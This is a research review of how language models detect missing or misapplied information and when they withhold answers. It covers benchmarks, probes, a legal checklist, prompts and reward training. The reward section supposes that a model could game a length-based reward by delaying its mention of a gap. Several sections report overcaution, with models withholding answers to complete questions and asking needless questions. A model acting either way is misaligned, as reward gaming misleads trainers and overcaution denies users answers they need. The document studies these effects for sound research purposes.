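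People did better than the models in the same study. The 83 participants whose results were included could usually tell which questions had no definite answer, and they spent about as long on these as on the others. They had seen examples of both kinds and had to choose between two labels, which is easier than noticing missing information unprompted. The models also had some help, because their prompt warned that information might be missing.

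### Does training models to reason make this worse?

The best-known evidence that reasoning training makes models less likely to abstain comes from AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025. It combines 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones lack a fact, but others rest on a false premise, need newer data or have no known answer, so the overall score covers much more than missing facts. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* reports that Kirichenko and colleagues found reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in the fields the training covered. Making models larger helped little.

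Training could encourage models to answer anyway. Suppose every training question has an answer, and a model gets 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I'd need to know your length of service" scores 0, so the model never gets a higher score by withholding an answer.

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same six families. The reasoning models had a much wider gap between their scores on answerable and unanswerable questions, and the researchers attribute this to the reasoning training. That is plausible, but the gap would also widen if the training only raised scores on answerable questions.

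Results for newer commercial models vary too much to support a single conclusion. In the Colorado study of unemployment claims, GPT 5.2 recognised 30% of the incomplete cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 8%. With ambiguous fund records, GPT-6.1 Sol made far fewer errors than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Neither study compares a model before and after reasoning training, so neither can show whether the loss that AbstentionBench measured persists in current models.

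### Can researchers read the gap from inside the model?

A model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing text, might show that information is missing even when the reply doesn't mention it. *Knowing When Not to Answer* looks for such signs with probes, which are simple classifiers that use the internal states at the end of a question, before the model has written anything, to estimate whether the question is answerable.

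Probes worked well on questions from the set they were trained on, with an average ranking score of 0.94 to 0.98 depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance. They also worked on similar sets. Probes trained on one set of maths problems with missing information scored 0.77 to 0.97 on another, and probes trained on one set of questions whose passage lacked the answer scored 0.77 to 0.90 on another. Between maths and passages, however, scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.94, depending on the model, the network layer and which kind of question the probe was trained on. A probe trained on questions that nobody can answer scored close to chance on one of the maths sets.

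There is therefore no evidence yet of a single, general signal that information is missing. The experiments also don't show that the signals identified so far affect the model's reply, because nobody altered those signals to see whether the reply changed.

Conversations were harder for a probe trained on single questions, which classified the user's information as sufficient one or two messages too early in 74 to 98% of them. Probes trained on conversations did well, scoring about 0.93, but a classifier given only the user's words scored 0.91, so most of what the probes detected was already visible in the text.

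The study then used the probes as a gate. When a probe flagged a single question, the system declined to answer. When it flagged a message in a conversation, the model asked a clarifying question. These are the percentages of single questions handled correctly and of conversations that ended in a correct result:

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
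| Single questions, no intervention | 37.8 | 37.8 | 42.7 | 31.5 |
| Single questions, prompt to abstain | 63.6 | 61.1 | 66.3 | 58.2 |
| Single questions, probe | 58.9 | 52.5 | 60.9 | 51.5 |
| Conversations, no intervention | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| Conversations, recap before answering | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 |
| Conversations, probe | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
| Conversations, gate with perfect knowledge | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |

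A one-line instruction to abstain beat the probe on single questions in all four models. In conversations, restating everything the user had said did at least as well as the probe.

In the last row, the gate was always right about whether the user had supplied the necessary details, yet Qwen still did worse with it than with no intervention. Better detection alone would not have helped, because Qwen did not make good use of the answers to its questions. The agents that looked up an investor's residence and then ignored it had a similar problem. *Knowing When Not to Answer* advises against using its probes as a safeguard.

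### True information about the wrong place or year

A model may use a correct fact without checking whether it applies to the question. For example, someone might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, and a search might return the correct figure for 1 January 2016 instead.

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, built 959 multiple-choice questions around this problem. Each comes with three short texts: one gives the right answer, one gives a true fact about another time, place or entity, and one makes a false claim about the right one. The last two point to the same wrong answer. Six open models first answered without any text, and the researchers then checked how often a misleading text changed an answer that had been right:

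| Misleading text | Switched to the wrong answer | Switched when the correct text was also present |
|---|---|---|
| True, but about something else | 29.3% | 0.9% |
| False | 75.4% | 21.0% |

The first row matters more for advice. A check for false statements would pass an American tax rule or last year's version of a rule, because both are true, even when they don't apply to the user. In the second column, models almost never chose the wrong year's figure when they also had the right one, which is encouraging. But a system that searches for the law without knowing the user's country may never retrieve the right text.

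Wang and colleagues also asked the models whether the out-of-scope text applied to the question, using 200 of the items. The models recognised the mismatch in only 62.4% of cases, although each text stated its time, place or entity. When they recognised it, they still chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time if given only that text. As with the missing premises, some errors come from not noticing the problem and others from noticing it but not acting on it. However, the models judged whether the text applied and answered the question in separate requests, so a model that recognised the mismatch when asked may not have considered it while answering.

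Telling the models to use only applicable text, and to abstain otherwise, roughly halved these errors, mainly because the models abstained far more often. Accuracy fell even when the correct text was available. The models had between 8 and 32 billion parameters and had to reply with a single letter, so a larger model with room to reason may do better.

### A checklist for unemployment claims

When the relevant rule is known, a system can check the question against a list of the facts the rule requires. Afane and colleagues built such a system for unemployment benefits in Colorado. They tested it on 250 questions and withheld between one and four critical facts from 56% of them.

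One of their examples concerns a worker who quit within a week of a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. The employer said that the cut was permanent, and the going rate for the job was $32 to $38. For the worker to qualify, the cut must have been unreasonable and the worker must have objected to it. The system handles a claim like this in stages:

1. It retrieves the relevant passages from the law and the official guide, keeping their exact wording. At this stage it may not draw any conclusions.
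2. One agent, a language model with its own instructions, turns the passages into a checklist, *R*. For the pay cut, the list includes the worker's objection and points to consider, such as whether colleagues had to take the same cut.
3. A second agent compares the list with the facts of the claim, *F*. It marks an item as satisfied only if it can quote a passage that meets it. It marks the others as unaddressed and decides whether each one is critical or irrelevant to this claim.
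4. A third agent reviews the work of the first two and can overrule the second.
5. If any critical items remain, the system returns "inconclusive" and lists the missing facts. Otherwise it decides the claim.

The gap set, *G*, contains the items in *R* that *F* leaves open. The second agent looks for items that the claim doesn't address, so the system can still reject a claim when the facts rule it out. It correctly decided 90% of the clearly ineligible cases.

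In the pay-cut example, the claim doesn't mention an objection. A strict reader would leave that item open, while another might infer an objection from the resignation. The third agent has to decide between such readings, and removing it as a separate step lowered accuracy on incomplete cases from 89% to 70%.

Afane and colleagues compared the checklist with an ordinary prompt and with a stronger one, which told the model to return "inconclusive" and name the missing facts when critical information was absent. All the systems had the same legal materials. The percentages of correct results were:

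| System | Complete cases | Incomplete cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary prompt | 84 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, stronger prompt | 90 | 44 |
| Gemini 3, ordinary prompt | 90 | 15 |
| Gemini 3, stronger prompt | 88 | 65 |
| GPT 5.2, ordinary prompt | 85 | 30 |
| GPT 5.2, stronger prompt | 68 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, checklist | 89 | 89 |

Only GPT 5.2 did much worse on complete cases with the stronger prompt. Gemini 3 lost two points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained six. So the fairest comparison for the checklist is with the stronger prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it runs on. The checklist doubled accuracy on incomplete cases and lowered it by one point on complete ones. Much of that gain doesn't require three agents. A single agent doing all the work in one pass got 75% of the incomplete cases and 83% of the complete ones right.

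With ordinary prompts, models did worst on cases missing only one fact. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 7% of these as incomplete, while GPT 5.2 recognised 70% of the cases missing four facts. The mistakes could also be one-sided. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the worker ineligible in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact.

Afane and colleagues cite research in which officials sought more facts in 87% of real claims, and suggest that the checklist's advantage would be even greater in practice. Reweighting their results to that mix supports this for two of the three models with the stronger prompt. For GPT 5.2 the advantage shrinks:

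0.87 × 90% + 0.13 × 68% = 87%

The checklist scores 89% whatever the mix, so its lead over GPT 5.2 falls from nine points to two. An agency that already uses GPT 5.2 might reasonably choose the simpler prompt, unless delays to clear claims do a lot of harm.

Real claims often contain vague or conflicting accounts, not just missing facts, and these may be harder to compare with a list.

### Checking the data against the question

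Yadav and colleagues tried a cheaper remedy for their mutual-fund questions. A prompt told the small open model gpt-oss-20b to state what the question asked for and what each data field measured before it answered. On 53 questions with ambiguous records, the results were:

| Outcome | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 38 | 9 |
| Questions back to the user | 1 | 33 |
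| Plainly correct answers | 11 | 0 |

The check prevented most of the wrong answers, mainly by making the model ask questions. But the model also asked in 21 of 53 cases where the records were fully labelled and no question was needed.

Whether this is worth it depends on how annoying an unnecessary question is compared with a wrong answer. Let *c* be the cost of an unnecessary question, with a wrong answer costing 1. A second coding of 107 answers, which included both ambiguous and labelled records, implies these totals:

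- Using the check costs 20 + 26*c*, for 20 wrong answers and 26 unnecessary questions.
- Asking every time costs 66*c*.
- Doing nothing costs about 47, almost all of it from wrong answers.

The check beats asking every time when 20 + 26*c* is less than 66*c*, so *c* must be above 0.5. It beats doing nothing when 20 + 26*c* is less than 47, so *c* must be below about 1.04:

| Cost of an unnecessary question | Check | Always ask | Do nothing |
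|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.6 | 6.6 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.75 | 39.5 | 49.5 | 47 |
| 1 | 46 | 66 | 47 |
| 2 | 72 | 132 | 47 |

That range is narrow, and odd for financial advice, because few people would find a needless question nearly as bad as a wrong figure. If a question is a tenth as bad as a mistake, as in the earlier invented example, asking every time is by far the best policy. The calculation assumes that everyone who is asked can answer.

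Yadav and colleagues conclude that the check needs a rule that lets the model answer when the data match the question. If such a rule cut the unnecessary questions from 26 to 10 without adding any wrong answers, the check would be the best choice for any *c* between about 0.36 and 2.7, which would make it useful in many more settings.

### Rewarding a model for stopping

Developers can also change what training rewards. Gu and colleagues used a method they call Judge-Then-Solve, which trained their two models to judge whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. If a model judged that it wasn't, it had to stop and withhold an answer.

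The models first learned the format from 1,091 worked examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for following it and for acting on their own judgement. The part of the reward that concerned the result was:

| Question | Withholds an answer | Answers correctly | Answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 1 | – | 0 |
| Complete | −1 | 1 | 0 |

This removes the incentive to guess at incomplete questions, while the −1 discourages over-hedging. Gu and colleagues also tried training with this part of the reward alone, and a prompt that told the models to check for missing information first. The results for each method, with its paired score, were:

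| Method | DeepSeek, incomplete withheld | DeepSeek, complete withheld | DeepSeek, paired score | Qwen, incomplete withheld | Qwen, complete withheld | Qwen, paired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 18.6% | 0.0% | 0.19 | 21.1% | 0.0% | 0.21 |
| Prompt only | 52.7% | 0.4% | 0.52 | 65.8% | 1.2% | 0.65 |
| Reward for the result alone | 52.7% | 0.6% | 0.52 | 63.6% | 1.0% | 0.63 |
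| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 7.6% | 0.81 | 72.4% | 5.3% | 0.67 |

Judge-Then-Solve was clearly the best method for DeepSeek, but for Qwen the prompt did almost as well without any training. After training, both models rarely answered when they had detected missing information, withholding an answer in more than 99% of these cases. But Qwen detected missing information in only 73% of incomplete questions, the same share as with the prompt.

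The training also lowered the share of complete questions answered correctly, from 91.8 to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5 to 93.4% for Qwen. Gu and colleagues consider this acceptable where an unsupported answer could do serious harm. The training questions were mostly mathematical, but some of the improvement carried over to the other subjects in the tests.

Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded their models for stopping soon after they identified the gap. If the reasoning has *n* sentences and sentence *k* is the first to mention missing information, the reward is

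r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n

where *a* is 1 if the model handles the question correctly and 0 if not. A model that mentions the gap in sentence 5, continues to sentence 20 and then withholds an answer gets 0.625. If it stops at sentence 6 instead, it gets 0.92. If it writes all 20 sentences and then answers anyway, it gets 0.125.

A model could also exploit the formula by delaying its first mention of the gap to raise its reward. A model that first mentioned the gap in sentence 19 of 20 and then withheld an answer would get a reward of 0.975, more than the one that stopped at sentence 6. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for this and found that the models shortened their reasoning instead.

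They compared their reward with two simpler ones on four small models:

| Reward | Change in accuracy on complete questions | Average reasoning on incomplete questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 1,261 tokens |
| Correct behaviour only | −2 points | 1,170 tokens |
| Correct behaviour, with a penalty for length | −9 points | 243 tokens |
| Correct behaviour, with a penalty for continuing after the gap | −3 points | 591 tokens |

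The new reward made the models better at withholding answers, by 14.7% on average according to the abstract and 17.5 points according to the results section. But all three rewards improved this, including the one that ignored length, so much of the gain may come from training on incomplete questions, which made up about 60% of the examples, rather than from efficiency. The new reward's clearer advantage is that it roughly halves the length of the reasoning without the loss of accuracy that a plain length penalty causes. The test questions came from the same two benchmarks as the training questions, so the improvement may be smaller on requests for advice.

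### What each remedy needs in advance

These remedies depend on different kinds of preparation:

| Remedy | What someone must have beforehand | Main cost observed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to withhold or ask | Nothing specific to the question | Some models withhold answers in clear cases |
| Checklist | An official guide to the required facts | Several model calls for each claim |
| Data check | Records whose fields the model can interpret | Many unnecessary questions |
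| Probe | Access to the model's internal states and labelled examples of the same kind | Does no better than a prompt |
| Training | Access to the model, labelled questions and an LLM judge | Fewer correct answers to complete questions |

The calculation for clinical risk scores belongs with the checklist, but it also needs a rule with fixed inputs and thresholds.

The remedies also produce different replies. The Colorado system lists the missing facts, so an official knows what to ask the worker or the employer. Gu and colleagues reward a model for withholding an answer, whether or not it explains what the user should supply. A developer who wanted conditional answers or stated assumptions would have to change that reward, because it doesn't encourage either.

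The checklist looks most promising where an official guide exists, but it depends on choosing the right guide. Afane and colleagues knew that every claim came from Colorado. A chatbot asked about dismissal has to establish which country's law applies before it can choose a guide, and a guide to one country's law may have no item for checking that the reader is in that country. The chatbot would need a separate first step that checks whether the jurisdiction is known and asks for it if necessary, which none of these studies tested.
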